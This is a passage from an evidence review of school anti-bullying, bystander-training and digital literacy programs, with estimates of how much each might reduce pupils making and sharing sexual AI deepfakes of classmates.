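Pupils' age is the factor most relevant to deepfakes, and anti-bullying programs tend to work less well with older pupils. In a second Finnish trial, with children aged 6 to 9 and 12 to 15, KiVa's effects were larger and more consistent in elementary school than in lower secondary school. In Italy, the number of victims fell significantly only in the younger group. Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues describe an Australian program that worked in grade 8 but not in grade 9, where pupils found the content less relevant. They warn against "aging up" lessons written for one grade to use in the next. Only five of their 28 trials included anyone in grade 10 or above, so there is little evidence on whether the programs work for 16-year-olds.

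Delivery also varies widely. The Welsh teachers' median lesson lasted 60 minutes instead of the full 90. More than half of the lesson records were missing. Teachers who completed them reported covering 90% of the content, but those who skip lessons probably also leave the records blank. Only five of the 11 KiVa schools could show a log of bullying cases. School staff said they had cut material to fit KiVa into a crowded timetable.

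The clearest numbers on how much delivery matters come from a Danish smoking program described by Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues. Compared with pupils in the control group, the odds of smoking were 56% lower in schools that delivered the program well and 30% lower in schools that delivered it moderately well. Schools that delivered it badly did not differ significantly from the control group. These figures probably exaggerate the value of good delivery, because a school organized enough to teach every lesson is likely to be good at other things that keep pupils from smoking. Still, a district that buys a program without setting aside time to teach it has little reason to expect the published effect.

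Outside support seems to help schools keep delivering a program as planned. Schools in a three-year English program followed the plan closely for the first two years, but delivery declined in the third, when the outside facilitators left. Axford and colleagues suspect that the Finnish and Italian schools had more intensive support than the Welsh ones.

Results differ between countries partly because the comparison schools were doing different things. The odds of being bullied fell by 43% in a Dutch trial of KiVa and by 13% in a later British trial. British law requires every school to have an anti-bullying policy, and the British trial compared KiVa with schools that kept teaching their usual social education lessons. Bowes and colleagues also point to larger social inequalities in the UK and to the pandemic, which disrupted training and lessons throughout their trial. In American districts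 whose schools already teach something similar, a new program will add less than the average suggests.

Study design can inflate results. In an age cohort study, researchers compare this year's 12-year-olds, who have had the program, with last year's 12-year-olds at the same school, who had not. Any other change between the two years, such as a new principal or a newspaper scandal, is counted as an effect of the program. Gaffney and colleagues found the largest effects in studies of this type, although design explained little of the overall variation in effects. They also recorded whether the evaluators had developed the program themselves, because earlier work had linked such conflicts of interest to larger effects. The Welsh trial is reassuring about this kind of bias, since two of the researchers had trained the schools in KiVa and the team still reported a null result.

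Most trials of anti-bullying programs measure bullying only at the end of the program, so they can't show whether the effects last. Only six of the 28 trials in the 2025 review followed pupils for longer. In an Australian cyberbullying program, the reductions in victimization and perpetration were still there a year later. Three programs that had no effect at the end had none six or twelve months later either. The Dutch trial of KiVa found larger effects after two years of the program than after one, so stopping after the first year could waste much of the money. These results don't rule out that effects fade after the lessons end, since researchers may be more inclined to follow up a program that worked.

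### How much carries over to sexual deepfakes

These trials measured bullying, so a district has to judge how much of the effect would apply to a boy who spends a few minutes in his bedroom making a fake nude. Some parts of a program would apply much more than others.

| Part of the program | How it reduces ordinary bullying | What it can do about a sexual deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised breaks, posters, vests | Adults see what happens, and pupils know it | Almost nothing, because the act happens on a phone and often at home |
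| Lessons about onlookers | The bully gets no laughs and gains no status | Makes showing the image less rewarding, but does nothing about one he keeps to himself |
| Lessons in empathy | Pupils think about how the victim feels | Can undermine the excuse that a fake hurts no one, if the lesson mentions fakes |
| Case team | Stops a known bully from carrying on | Can protect the victim at school and deter more images, but cannot recall the first one |
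| Parents' guide | Parents notice signs and contact the school | Reaches the home, where the phone is, though few parents take part |

Anti-bullying programs will probably reduce AI-enabled harassment less than they reduce bullying, because they work mostly by gradually changing behavior that pupils repeat in front of others. KiVa's case team, for example, tries to stop repeat incidents, but with a deepfake the first incident may cause most of the harm.

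The KiVa team also has to find out about the harassment. Shahrour and Ibrahim (2026), in *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, observe that sexual and online aggression are especially likely to be missing from adults' records, and few teenagers are comfortable telling a counselor about AI-generated sexual content. Even after a report, the KiVa script would need extra steps for a deepfake, because it deals with the relationship between two pupils. Shahrour and Ibrahim's list for online abuse includes preserving the evidence, reporting the content to the platform and protecting the victim's privacy.

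KiVa's theory assumes that bullies want an audience, but about a quarter of the few makers in Thorn's 2024 survey had never shown anyone the image they made. Lessons about onlookers will do little to stop such makers.

Both British trials of KiVa counted pupils as bullied only if they reported being bullied "2 or 3 times a month" or more over the last couple of months. Pupils who answered "once or twice" counted as not bullied. The same rule applied to bullying others, so a boy who made one fake nude and did nothing else would have counted as a non-bully, whether or not his school used the program. The headline results therefore don't measure KiVa's effect on one-off acts.

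Anti-bullying programs might have a similar effect on AI-enabled harassment because they have reduced new forms of abuse before. In its first Finnish trial, KiVa reduced every type of victimization that researchers asked about, including cyberbullying and sexual bullying, although it wasn't designed mainly for the internet. Across the literature, effects on cyberbullying are about as large as those on in-person bullying, and among teenagers they may be larger. This suggests that the programs work by changing something that still affects pupils when they are online, such as their sense of what their friends will tolerate. If the programs worked through supervision in school corridors, their effect online should be much smaller.

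Much of the harm in a typical school case is also social. At Westfield, according to the lawsuit, the boy shared the images with a Snapchat group. He would have had less reason to share them if the group had reacted with disgust, which is the reaction KiVa tries to teach. KiVa's empathy lessons could also matter, since Bowes and colleagues estimated that a rise in empathy for victims accounted for about 22% of the program's effect on victimization. However, pupils in KiVa schools felt less able to defend a victim than pupils elsewhere.

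Programs against dating violence may be more relevant to AI-enabled harassment than KiVa is, because they deal with how boys and girls treat each other. One American program for grades 8 and 9, lasting about five months, reduced psychological abuse and moderate physical violence, and the differences remained four years later. Expect Respect, a Texas program that Gaffney and colleagues describe, covers both bullying and sexual harassment through weekly classes, staff training and support services. A school could add a fake-nude case to lessons like these more naturally than to a lesson about name-calling.

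Anti-bullying programs probably reduce the sharing and forwarding of images about as much as they reduce cyberbullying, but they probably do less to stop pupils from making the images. A district could reasonably plan on half the published effect, though this is a guess. In a school of 1,000 pupils where 20 make such images, that would mean about three fewer makers, instead of the five expected from the full effect.

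Three fewer makers of deepfakes would not justify 15 hours of every pupil's year. The 22 fewer victims of ordinary bullying might, though that figure comes from British primary schools and older pupils may benefit less. A district that wants KiVa or a similar program should therefore adopt it to reduce bullying and treat any reduction in deepfakes as a bonus. The easiest way to reduce deepfakes further is to add a fake-nude case to the existing lessons and give the case team a procedure for handling images.

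## What bystander training achieves

Bystander training teaches pupils who see abuse to discourage it, report it and support the victim. In trials, anti-bullying programs that include such training have reduced face-to-face bullying by about a quarter, but it is unclear whether they reduced cyberbullying. Training against sexual violence makes people more likely to step in, and the effect lasts a few months. In one large trial in American high schools, about a fifth fewer pupils admitted committing sexual violence in schools that ran such a program than in schools that did not, though the reduction was not clear among boys. All these trials took place before nudify tools became common.

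### How an audience affects a bully

Researchers classify pupils who watch bullying as those who join in (assistants), encourage the bully (reinforcers), ignore it or leave (outsiders), or try to stop it (defenders), as *The Association between Internalizing Symptoms and Witnessing School Bullying and Defending Behavior* explains. Bystanders to forwarded nudes respond in similar ways, according to *Understanding Bystander’s Response and Intentions in Non-Consensual Sexting*. Harmful responses include gossiping about, insulting or shunning the victim.

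KiVa's designers assume that bullies want status. If so, a program can reduce bullying by changing how bystanders react, even if the bully feels no more sympathy for the victim.

Up to 80% of pupils say they have witnessed bullying, but only 20% to 30% intervene, and for cyberbullying the figure may be as low as 10%, according to *Usability of a Technology-Based Bystander Bullying Intervention for Middle School Students*. A widely used model divides intervening into five steps: noticing the event, seeing that it is serious, accepting responsibility, knowing what to do and acting. Even well-meaning people can fail at any step, as *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (2026) points out. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention* describes two ways that other witnesses make failure more likely. Each person may assume that someone else will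 act, or may take everyone's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both are likely in a group chat with 30 silent members.

Fake nudes often reach other students. Education Week (2025) reported that more than half of the 24 makers in Thorn's 2024 survey had shared the images with friends or people at their school. More teenagers see these images than make them. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that 44% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Nearly one in four of those, or about one teenager in ten overall, said it showed themselves or someone they knew.

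### What a bystander to a deepfake can do

The easiest thing a bystander can do is refuse to forward the image. Many teenagers already seem to do this with real nudes. In an older Thorn survey, almost one in four people aged 13 to 17 had received or been shown a nude of a peer without that person's knowledge, but only 7% admitted sharing one, according to The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024). Some pupils may not realize that forwarding is itself an offense. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends teaching them that passing on a sexual deepfake is also abuse in its *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026).

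Bystanders can also object. Link Up Lab's *Deepfakes/AI Nudes* (2026), a guide for parents, teachers and coaches, comes with a short video in which a boy shows a friend an AI nude of a classmate and the friend speaks up. Objecting is harder than refusing to forward, because the bystander has to think of what to say on the spot and may lose a friend. The guide includes a discussion question on how to call out disrespectful behavior without losing a friendship.

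A bystander can report the image to the platform and to an adult. Pupils need to know how to do this safely, because a sexual deepfake of a minor counts as child sexual abuse material, and a pupil who screenshots it as evidence may be storing an illegal image. eSafety's *Deepfake damage in schools* advises writing down links, account names and a description instead.

Finally, a bystander can support the victim. Link Up Lab suggests checking in privately, listening without judgment and reminding the victim that they are not alone. This doesn't require the courage to act in front of other people, and it may matter a great deal to someone who thinks the whole school is laughing.

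Bystanders sometimes stay silent because they fear becoming the next target. *Defending Behavior and Victimization* found that, in ordinary bullying, pupils who comforted victims, confronted bullies or told an adult were no more likely to become victims themselves. This was true in both the pupils' own reports and those of their peers. Teachers can tell pupils this, while noting that nobody has checked whether it holds for deepfakes.

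Reporting only helps if adults respond well, and many teenagers doubt that they will. ConnectSafely's *Deepfake Nudes* reports that 72% of teenagers expected to tell a trusted adult if someone made a deepfake nude of them, but only 48% of actual victims did. Pupils at the Louisiana school that expelled a victim have good reason to doubt adults. eSafety tells schools to put one senior member of staff in charge, contact the police before anyone else, give the victim a say in decisions and share information only with those who need it. If a school without such a procedure trains bystanders to report, they may learn that reporting is pointless.

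Existing training, such as KiVa's role play, prepares pupils for some of these actions. Green Dot, an American program against sexual and dating violence, teaches bystanders to act directly, distract the people involved, or delegate to someone better placed. With a deepfake, a pupil could tell the boy to delete it, change the subject in the group chat, or ask an older brother or a coach to speak to him. A school would need to add practice in refusing to forward the image and in reporting it without saving a copy.

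### Trials of bystander programs against bullying

The most recent review, *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026), covers 23 controlled studies of programs with a bystander component, 17 of them randomized. The reviewers could not combine the outcomes as most of the studies reported them, so each main result comes from only two or three studies. A risk ratio of 0.75 means that the share of pupils who did something was a quarter lower than in the comparison schools.

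| Outcome | Programs in the pooled studies | Pupils | Result (95% confidence interval) | Certainty, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying others | KiVa in Wales and Italy; Friendly Attac, a computer game | 5,320 | Risk ratio 0.75 (0.60 to 0.95) | High |
| Being bullied | KiVa in Wales and Finland; Friendly Attac | 9,081 | Risk ratio 0.63 (0.40 to 0.99) | High |
| Cyberbullying others | KiVa in Finland; Friendly Attac | 14,101 | Risk ratio 0.93 (0.61 to 1.40) | Very low |
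| Defending or other helpful behavior | Friendly Attac; a befriending scheme; an anti-bullying curriculum | 1,103 | 0.06 points higher (−0.18 to 0.30) | Very low |
| Asking an adult for help | A drama program; an anti-bullying curriculum | 827 | 0.03 points lower (−0.43 to 0.37) | Very low |

The "high" certainty rating seems generous for the 0.63 estimate. The reviewers gave the Finnish study behind it 4 out of 28 points for quality, and the estimate's confidence interval runs from a 60% reduction to almost none. None of the review's 23 studies appeared after 2020, so it leaves out the trial by Bowes and colleagues in 118 British schools, which found a smaller effect on victims and no reduction in the number of bullies. A district should expect less than a 37% drop in victims.

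The cyberbullying result is inconclusive. If 20 pupils in 1,000 would make a sexual deepfake without the training, a risk ratio of 0.93 means 19 would with it, but the interval runs from 12 to 28. The best evidence on cyberbullying still comes from the much larger set of school programs described above, which reduced it.

Friendly Attac, a game designed to encourage young adolescents to help victims of cyberbullying, is the closest of these programs to what a school would want for deepfakes. Its randomized trial found no significant effect on defending, bullying or cyberbullying. This is only one trial of one game, but it is a reason not to buy an app and assume it works.

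### Why bullying can fall when defending does not rise

Bezerra and colleagues found that bystander programs led to less bullying but no clear increase in defending, which is surprising if the programs work by turning onlookers into defenders. The mix of studies they pooled explains much of this discrepancy. The victimization data come from KiVa and Friendly Attac, but only Friendly Attac also contributed to a pooled result on defending. The review therefore mostly compares KiVa's effect on bullying with other programs' effect on defending.

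The individual studies are more mixed. Of the 15 that measured defending, seven found a significant increase, including two studies of KiVa. Six found no significant change, one reported an improvement without testing it, and another KiVa study had mixed results, with less defending in one group of pupils.

KiVa could also reduce bullying through its case team, without help from onlookers. The trials compare schools that received the whole package with schools that received none. To find out what the bystander lessons add, researchers would have to compare KiVa with and without them.

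Onlookers can also change in ways that questionnaires about defending do not measure. A pupil who used to laugh and now walks away has stopped rewarding the bully but has not defended anyone. Bezerra and colleagues favor this explanation. They also suggest that pupils may have become more willing to seek help from adults. Their pooled result for asking an adult shows no sign of this, but it includes too few pupils to rule it out.

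Less bullying also means fewer chances to defend someone. For example, if a program cuts a class's incidents from 20 a term to 15 and somebody still steps in during five of them, victims get help in a third of cases instead of a quarter. A scale based on how often pupils say they defended someone would miss this improvement.

Other reviews are more encouraging about defending. Bezerra and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis of 12 studies with 12,784 participants, which found that anti-bullying programs increased defending by g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.29). For online abuse, *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Cyberbullying Prevention Programs' Impact on Cyber-Bystander Behavior* (Torgal and colleagues, 2021) pooled nine studies and found g = 0.29 (−0.03 to 0.61), which is larger than the estimate for defending in general but not statistically significant. Most likely, there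 is a modest effect that nine studies were too few to confirm.

Both reviews found larger effects among older pupils. In the 2012 analysis, the effect on defending was 0.43 in high schools and 0.14 among younger pupils. Whole-school programs tend to work better with younger children, so bystander training may be a better use of time in a high school than another round of general anti-bullying lessons. Torgal and colleagues also found larger effects in programs that try to increase empathy for the victim.

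### Trials of bystander training against sexual violence

Sexual deepfakes have more in common with sexual harassment than with name-calling, so trials of programs against sexual violence may be a better guide. In the most important one, researchers randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools to run the Green Dot program or carry on as usual. *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2017) reports the results over the next four years.

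Educators from local rape crisis centers gave a 50-minute talk to pupils every year. They and school staff then invited pupils whom others respected or copied, not necessarily the best students or athletes, to a five-hour training session. The idea was that if 12% to 15% of pupils learned to step in, the rest would follow their example. The share of trained pupils rose from 8% in the first year to 13% in the fourth.

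The proportion of pupils who admitted committing sexual violence was 17% lower in the Green Dot schools in the third year (prevalence ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99) and 21% lower in the fourth (0.79, 0.67 to 0.94). The proportion who had been victims was 12% to 13% lower in those years. Fewer pupils also reported being victims of sexual harassment and stalking, but only in the third year. *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth* reports that a separate analysis traced the reduction in sexual violence to changes in what pupils found acceptable and in their behaviour as bystanders.

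Coker and colleagues also estimate that Green Dot prevented 120 acts of sexual violence per school in the third year, but the ratios are a safer guide. The researchers added up how often pupils said they had done each of three things, counting "ten or more times" as ten. Four pupils who gave that answer for all three would add 120 acts to their school's total. The team excluded pupils who gave contradictory answers, and including them did not change the findings, but a few extreme answers can still change the total substantially.

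Perpetration fell clearly among girls but not among boys. This is the trial's biggest limitation for deepfake prevention, because boys make the images in nearly every known school case. Coker and colleagues say the trial may have been too small to show an effect for each sex separately. A program aimed at boys may do better. Coker and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial of Coaching Boys into Men, in which male high-school athletes reported less physical dating violence over time.

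Pupils in the Green Dot schools knew their school had a program against violence, which may have made some less willing to admit violence. The share of pupils present who completed the survey fell from 93% at the start to 77% in the fourth year, although this share was about the same in both groups of schools.

The evidence from colleges is weaker. *Bystander Programs* reports that more than 100 colleges and universities have used Green Dot, but criticizes the supporting data for a response rate below 50%. Coker and colleagues report that unwanted sex was 25% less common on a campus with a bystander program than on two campuses without one, but the campuses were not randomly assigned.

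### Intentions, actions and assaults

Bystander programs change what people intend to do more than what they do. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019), published by the Campbell Collaboration, reviews 27 studies, 22 in colleges and five in secondary schools.

Intentions to step in rose by g = 0.41 one to four months after the training and were still 0.23 higher after six months to a year. Actions, such as walking a drunk friend home, rose by 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) at one to four months. Kettrey and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about five more helpful acts per person per month. After six months to a year, the effect on actions was 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32) and no longer statistically significant.

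The review also measured the steps that lead to action, at one to four months:

| Step | Effect (g, with 95% confidence interval) | What the step involves with a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.19) | Seeing the image, which usually happens because someone sends or shows it |
| Seeing that it is serious | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.55) | Rejecting the excuse that a fake hurts no one |
| Accepting responsibility | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.61) | Not leaving it to others in the group chat |
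| Knowing what to do | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.83), one study | Knowing whom to tell and how to report without saving the image |
| Acting | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) | Objecting, reporting or supporting the victim |

Training improved every step except noticing that someone is in danger. This step matters least for deepfakes, because a pupil who receives a fake nude can hardly miss the danger, as a student at a party might.

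Kettrey and colleagues found no significant effect on sexual assault, however, in the six studies that asked participants whether they had committed it. The four studies that followed people for six months to a year gave g = 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30), or an odds ratio of 0.83 (0.58 to 1.20) using the same conversion as for cyberbullying. This does not contradict Green Dot, which found a reduction of about the same size in a much larger sample. Kettrey and colleagues could not include the Green Dot high schools in their calculations because that study surveyed whole schools and did not follow individual pupils.

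The six studies were also unlikely to find much effect. Most bystanders would never have assaulted anyone, so teaching them to stop other people would hardly change their own answers about committing assault. Any benefit would show up among their friends and classmates, whom the Green Dot study surveyed and most college studies did not.

The results for intentions and actions could be too high because nearly all the randomized studies relied on participants' own reports, and in most of them the researchers had developed the program or had close ties to its developers.

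### What this could mean for deepfakes

If Green Dot reduced the making of sexual deepfakes as much as it reduced sexual violence, a school with 20 makers per 1,000 pupils would have three or four fewer makers by the third year. This is about the same as the estimate above for a whole-school program at half its published effect. But Green Dot takes only about 1,500 pupil-hours, for a yearly talk to 1,000 pupils and five hours with 130 of them, while KiVa's lessons take 15,000. The time saved depends on having outside educators, whom the Kentucky schools got for free.

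A district that runs both kinds of program should not add the two estimates together. Both train onlookers, so they would partly prevent the same cases.

Bystander training might do more to limit the spread of images than to stop pupils from making them. Suppose a boy sends a fake nude to 10 pupils, and 20% of everyone who receives it forward it to four others. Each recipient then leads to 0.8 new recipients on average, and the image eventually reaches 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 pupils. If training cuts the share who forward it by a quarter, to 15%, each recipient leads to 0.6 new ones and the total halves to 25.

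These numbers are made up, and real images spread less neatly. Some pupils would receive the picture twice, and a boy who posts it to a group of 200 can reach them all without anyone forwarding it. Neither Bezerra's review nor Kettrey's includes forwarding as an outcome, so the size of any real effect is unknown. But the example shows why a lesson that persuades only a few pupils could still be worth giving, if it explicitly tells them not to pass the image on. Since the effect on actions fades within about six months, schools should repeat that lesson at least twice a year.

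## What digital literacy lessons and warning messages achieve

Digital literacy lessons teach pupils to judge what they see online and behave safely and decently there. Warning messages appear on the screen of someone who seems about to break a rule or come to harm. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of a lesson about sexual deepfakes. Lessons on related subjects, such as sexual violence and the sharing of real nudes, often change what pupils know or believe, but researchers have found little change in their behavior. In a large Japanese trial, warnings reduced rule-breaking by women for about 12 weeks and had no clear effect on men.

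### Three kinds of lesson

Schools use "digital literacy" to describe different kinds of lessons. Some teach pupils to spot fakes, some teach them to protect their own photos, and some teach them not to make or share fakes of other people. Only the last kind addresses the person who does the harm.

Learning to spot fakes mostly protects students against fraud and false news. One girl whom Ringrose and colleagues interviewed in England remembered learning about a woman who sent a great deal of money to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt, with AI photos of the actor in the hospital. That is useful to know, but a fake nude harms the classmate it depicts even if it fools no one. The boys who share it in a group chat usually know it is fake because one of them made it. Another girl said of fake videos of politicians that "even if you know it's fake, it still sticks in your brain".

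Pupils need to know that deepfakes exist and how easy they are to make, because they are then more likely to believe a victim who says the picture is not of her. Ringrose and colleagues cite an English survey in which 61% of children did not know or understand the word "deepfake". A teacher can explain it in a few minutes, without exercises in spotting fakes.

Lessons on protecting photos were designed for real nudes, which the victim usually took herself. The best-known British example is Think Before You Share, a campaign by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images of children and gets them taken down. Anglia Ruskin University's *Talk about awkward* reports that 89% of teenagers surveyed agreed the campaign would make them think before sharing an image of themselves. Reports to a service that helps children remove their images from the internet also rose by 44% from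 the previous year. But the survey asked teenagers to predict their own caution, and reports could have risen because more children needed help. The evaluation also came out of the 18-month partnership that developed the campaign (Internet Watch Foundation, 2025).

Even a very successful campaign of this sort would do little about deepfakes, since a nudify tool needs only an ordinary clothed photo. To be safe, a girl would have to stay out of yearbooks, team pages and her friends' accounts. Some teenagers are trying to do this. Fowler reports that nearly one in ten of those who worry about deepfakes has deleted an account.

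These lessons may also give perpetrators an excuse. One Australian perpetrator interviewed by Flynn and colleagues belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures from a woman's OnlyFans account. He said, "if you don't want something out there, you don't put it out there". A school comes close to endorsing that view if it teaches girls to post less but doesn't teach boys anything.

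Lessons against making and sharing fakes are newer. In Common Sense's *Deepfake Nudes & Consent*, written with Thorn, students discuss why using someone's likeness without permission violates consent, why the harm is real even though the image isn't, and a dilemma about sharing. In England, schools have had to cover deepfakes and AI-generated sexual imagery with pupils aged 11 to 16 since September 2026. The PSHE Association, which supports teachers of personal, social and health education, announced lesson plans for this purpose in *New deepfake lessons to help safeguard children against AI-generated sexual imagery* (2026). The lessons, produced with support from the Home Office, cover the law, the motives for making deepfakes, the harm they do, where victims can get help, and ways to pause and think before acting.

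### What teenagers already believe

Most teenagers already disapprove of sexual deepfakes. Of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% thought making it without permission should be illegal, and 23% thought "no one gets hurt". In one of Thorn's surveys, 20% thought making deepfake nudes was legal, so a minority, though not a tiny one, still needs convincing.

As a rough estimate, suppose a school of 1,000 has 20 pupils who would make a sexual deepfake, and a fifth of them believe it is legal. If a lesson corrected that belief in all of them, and they all then decided against making one, it would prevent four cases. On the same assumptions, correcting the belief that no one gets hurt would prevent about five. Some pupils probably hold both beliefs, so information alone would probably prevent fewer than nine of the 20 cases.

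That ceiling could be too low, because makers are probably more likely than other pupils to hold these beliefs. If half of them did, the ceiling would be ten. The actual effect would be smaller, because no lesson convinces everyone and a boy who learns that something is illegal may still do it.

Lessons have more room to change beliefs about viewing sexual deepfakes than about making them. Flynn and colleagues describe an American survey in which most people found it unacceptable to make sexual deepfakes but were more tolerant of searching for them and looking at them. Those who found making them acceptable most often said the deepfakes did no harm. A lesson that deals only with making deepfakes therefore misses the more common tolerance of viewing them, which affects whether an image spreads.

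Only 20% of teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had discussed AI sexual content with a trusted adult, and more than a third wanted to but did not know how to start. Fowler reports that the pediatrician Kellen Glinder suggests asking teenagers what they have heard about other kids making fake pictures, rather than whether they have done it. This advice would serve teachers as well as parents. If a teenager answers that the picture wasn't real, the adult should ask what happens after somebody saves it rather than lecture.

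### Why perpetrators do it

Whether a lesson can work depends on why people make these images. The people Flynn and colleagues interviewed mentioned four motives: money, curiosity, revenge and the approval of friends. Only victims mentioned money, describing strangers who had threatened to share fakes unless the victim paid.

People who want revenge are the hardest to deter with information. After his relationship with an employee ended, one man sent sexual deepfakes of her to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. He told the interviewer that he had known how much harm he might cause. He wanted to cause that harm, and a lesson explaining it would have told him nothing new.

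Curiosity looks like a more promising motive for lessons and warnings to address. One perpetrator described getting an idea, wanting to see what it would look like, and feeling a "buzz" at being able to create it. Someone like that might not make the image if he thought about the woman first. But curiosity was seldom the only motive, and all ten perpetrators had shared images as well as made them. Fascination with the technology was also strongest among those over 35, who had grown up without it, whereas a 14-year-old's curiosity is more likely to be about the girl than the technology.

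Friends' approval mattered a good deal. One man said his friends were in awe of his images and asked how he had made them. Nobody told him not to send them. To work for him, a lesson would have had to change what his friends said, which is an argument for teaching the whole class instead of singling out likely offenders.

The perpetrators also tended to agree that deepfakes were harmful in general but to exempt their own. One thought that malicious fakes that look real were harmful, but that fakes that are clearly a joke were fine. A poster saying that deepfakes hurt people would not challenge that distinction, but a lesson might if it used the kind of case he had in mind, where everyone in the chat knew the picture was a joke, and showed that the victim still had to go to school the next day.

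Teaching the law has a similar weakness. None of the ten perpetrators had faced any legal penalty, and the police took no action when three of the victims went to them. Pupils will notice if their teacher describes a serious crime and the last boy who committed it was suspended for only two days. Seven of the ten had also shared real sexual images without consent, which suggests a habit more than a misunderstanding about AI. Ten adults are too few to show how common any of these motives is.

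### Whether lessons change behavior

Evaluations of cyberbullying programs offer some evidence on whether practicing skills works better than receiving information. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020), the government report on the meta-analysis used earlier, ranks named programs with published evaluations by their effect on cyberbullying perpetration. EMOTIC had the largest effect, but it has only one evaluation, without random assignment. Cyberprogram 2.0, a Spanish course built on role play and case studies, came second, and both of its evaluations used random assignment. i-SAFE, an American internet safety curriculum, had the smallest effect. Media Heroes, a German course for classes of about 13-year-olds, ranked between Cyberprogram 2.0 and i-SAFE.

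The ranking is at best weak evidence that rehearsing works and informing doesn't, because it rests on one to three studies per program and the programs also differ in length, country and much else.

Polanin and colleagues' figures only weakly support their further conclusion that schools need programs aimed specifically at cyberbullying. Programs that targeted cyberbullying had an effect on perpetration of g = −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.09), compared with −0.15 (−0.30 to 0.01) for general programs. They based the conclusion on the general programs' effect not being statistically significant, but it narrowly missed significance, and chance could easily explain the small difference between the two estimates (p = 0.61). A district with a good general program has no strong reason to replace it with one aimed at cyberbullying.

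The more worrying evidence comes from sexual violence prevention, where lessons have the longest record. *Preventing Sexual Violence* (Porat, Gantman and colleagues, 2024) covers nearly 300 studies of prevention efforts from 1985 to 2018, mostly from American colleges. Almost every program tried to change ideas, such as the belief that victims bring assaults on themselves, on the assumption that behavior would then change.

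The programs changed participants' ideas by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Self-reported perpetration fell by 0.03 and victimization by 0.05, but neither drop was statistically significant. In the 62 studies that measured both ideas and behavior, programs that changed ideas more did not reliably change behavior more (the correlation was 0.14, also not statistically significant).

The formula used earlier for cyberbullying can illustrate this gap in a school with 20 makers per 1,000 pupils. If behavior changed as much as ideas did, about 10 makers per 1,000 would remain. With the effect on perpetration that Porat and colleagues found, 19 would remain, with a margin of error from no reduction to two or three fewer makers. A district that judged its lessons by an attitude questionnaire could therefore believe it had halved the number of makers when it had reduced it by one per 1,000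 pupils.

The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Nearly all the data are self-reported, and a student who learns what counts as assault may recognize and report something he did that he would not have reported before. That would hide a real improvement. The attitude scores are probably too high, because students in many studies are lectured about false beliefs and then asked whether they hold them. Correcting for both problems would narrow the gap, but only a large correction would make lessons look effective at reducing violence.

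Green Dot, which reduced admitted sexual violence in Kentucky high schools by about a fifth, did much better than this average. Besides teaching lessons, it also trained influential pupils for five hours and ran for years. Shifting Boundaries, a program for American pupils aged 11 to 13, also stands out. It combined lessons with posters, written agreements between pupils to keep their distance, and extra staff in the places where pupils said they felt unsafe. Porat and colleagues want more programs to change people's surroundings in this way. For a boy with a nudify tool, the relevant surroundings are his phone and his friends, so their argument supports making the tools harder to reach.

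In a commentary on the review, Elise Lopez and Mary Koss suggested that schools teach practical skills for having consensual sex, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence Show No Evidence of Curbing Assaults*. A similar lesson on deepfakes might have students rehearse what to say when a friend suggests using a nudify tool on someone they both know. This approach seems sensible, but it is also untested.

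### The nearest trials to a deepfake lesson

The closest anyone has come to testing a deepfake lesson is a British trial of Send Me a Pic?, a course about real nudes. The National Crime Agency, the UK's police force for serious and organized crime, produced its four 45-minute lessons. Pupils aged 12 to 14 watch film clips of simulated text conversations and discuss them. They learn to recognize pressure to send a nude, and the last lesson covers groups that pass one around.

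*Send Me a Pic?* (Barton-Crosby, Duysak and colleagues, 2023), a plan for a full trial, reports results from a pilot of an earlier version. Pupils filled in questionnaires before and after, and there was no comparison group. They blamed victims less afterward, but no other outcome changed significantly. The drop in blame is welcome, since victims who expect blame have less reason to ask for help.

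The full trial randomly assigns whole schools, with a recruitment target of at least 60. Its main outcome is knowledge. Pupils read five scenarios and earn a point for each suitable response they identify, up to 23. The trial also measures victim-blaming and pupils' confidence in supporting a friend, but not whether anyone shares fewer images.

The trial's design makes it hard to measure effects on behavior later. Barton-Crosby and colleagues expect any change in behavior to come one to three years after the lessons. But the comparison schools were due to receive the same lessons in the summer term of the same school year, after the final questionnaire, which would leave no untaught schools to compare against. Researchers often use this arrangement because schools are more willing to join a trial if they all get the lessons eventually. NatCen's *Evaluation of Send Me a Pic?*, the research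 institute's page about the trial, lists schools recruited in 2023 and 2024 but gives no results.

Two completed studies on related topics had mixed results, even on knowledge. *Effectiveness of a school-based educational video intervention* compared 36 girls at a high school in Indonesia who watched six videos about sexual violence through technology with 33 girls who did not. The girls who watched knew more and were more aware of the problem, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ. *Growing up without violence (GWV)* describes a trial in Brazil that randomly assigned 60 schools to teach a course on sexual abuse and exploitation or to carry on as usual. Pupils' knowledge of the risks was practically identical in the two groups (a difference of 0.02 points, −0.19 to 0.23), possibly because schools did not deliver enough of the course.

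*Evaluating a sexual violence primary prevention program in Australian secondary schools* describes a planned pilot trial that is closer to the subject. Grade 9 pupils will have three 90-minute sessions, including one in which a lawyer covers image-based abuse and one on digital safety and what bystanders can do. The program aims to improve pupils' knowledge, attitudes and intentions, which are not the same as their behavior.

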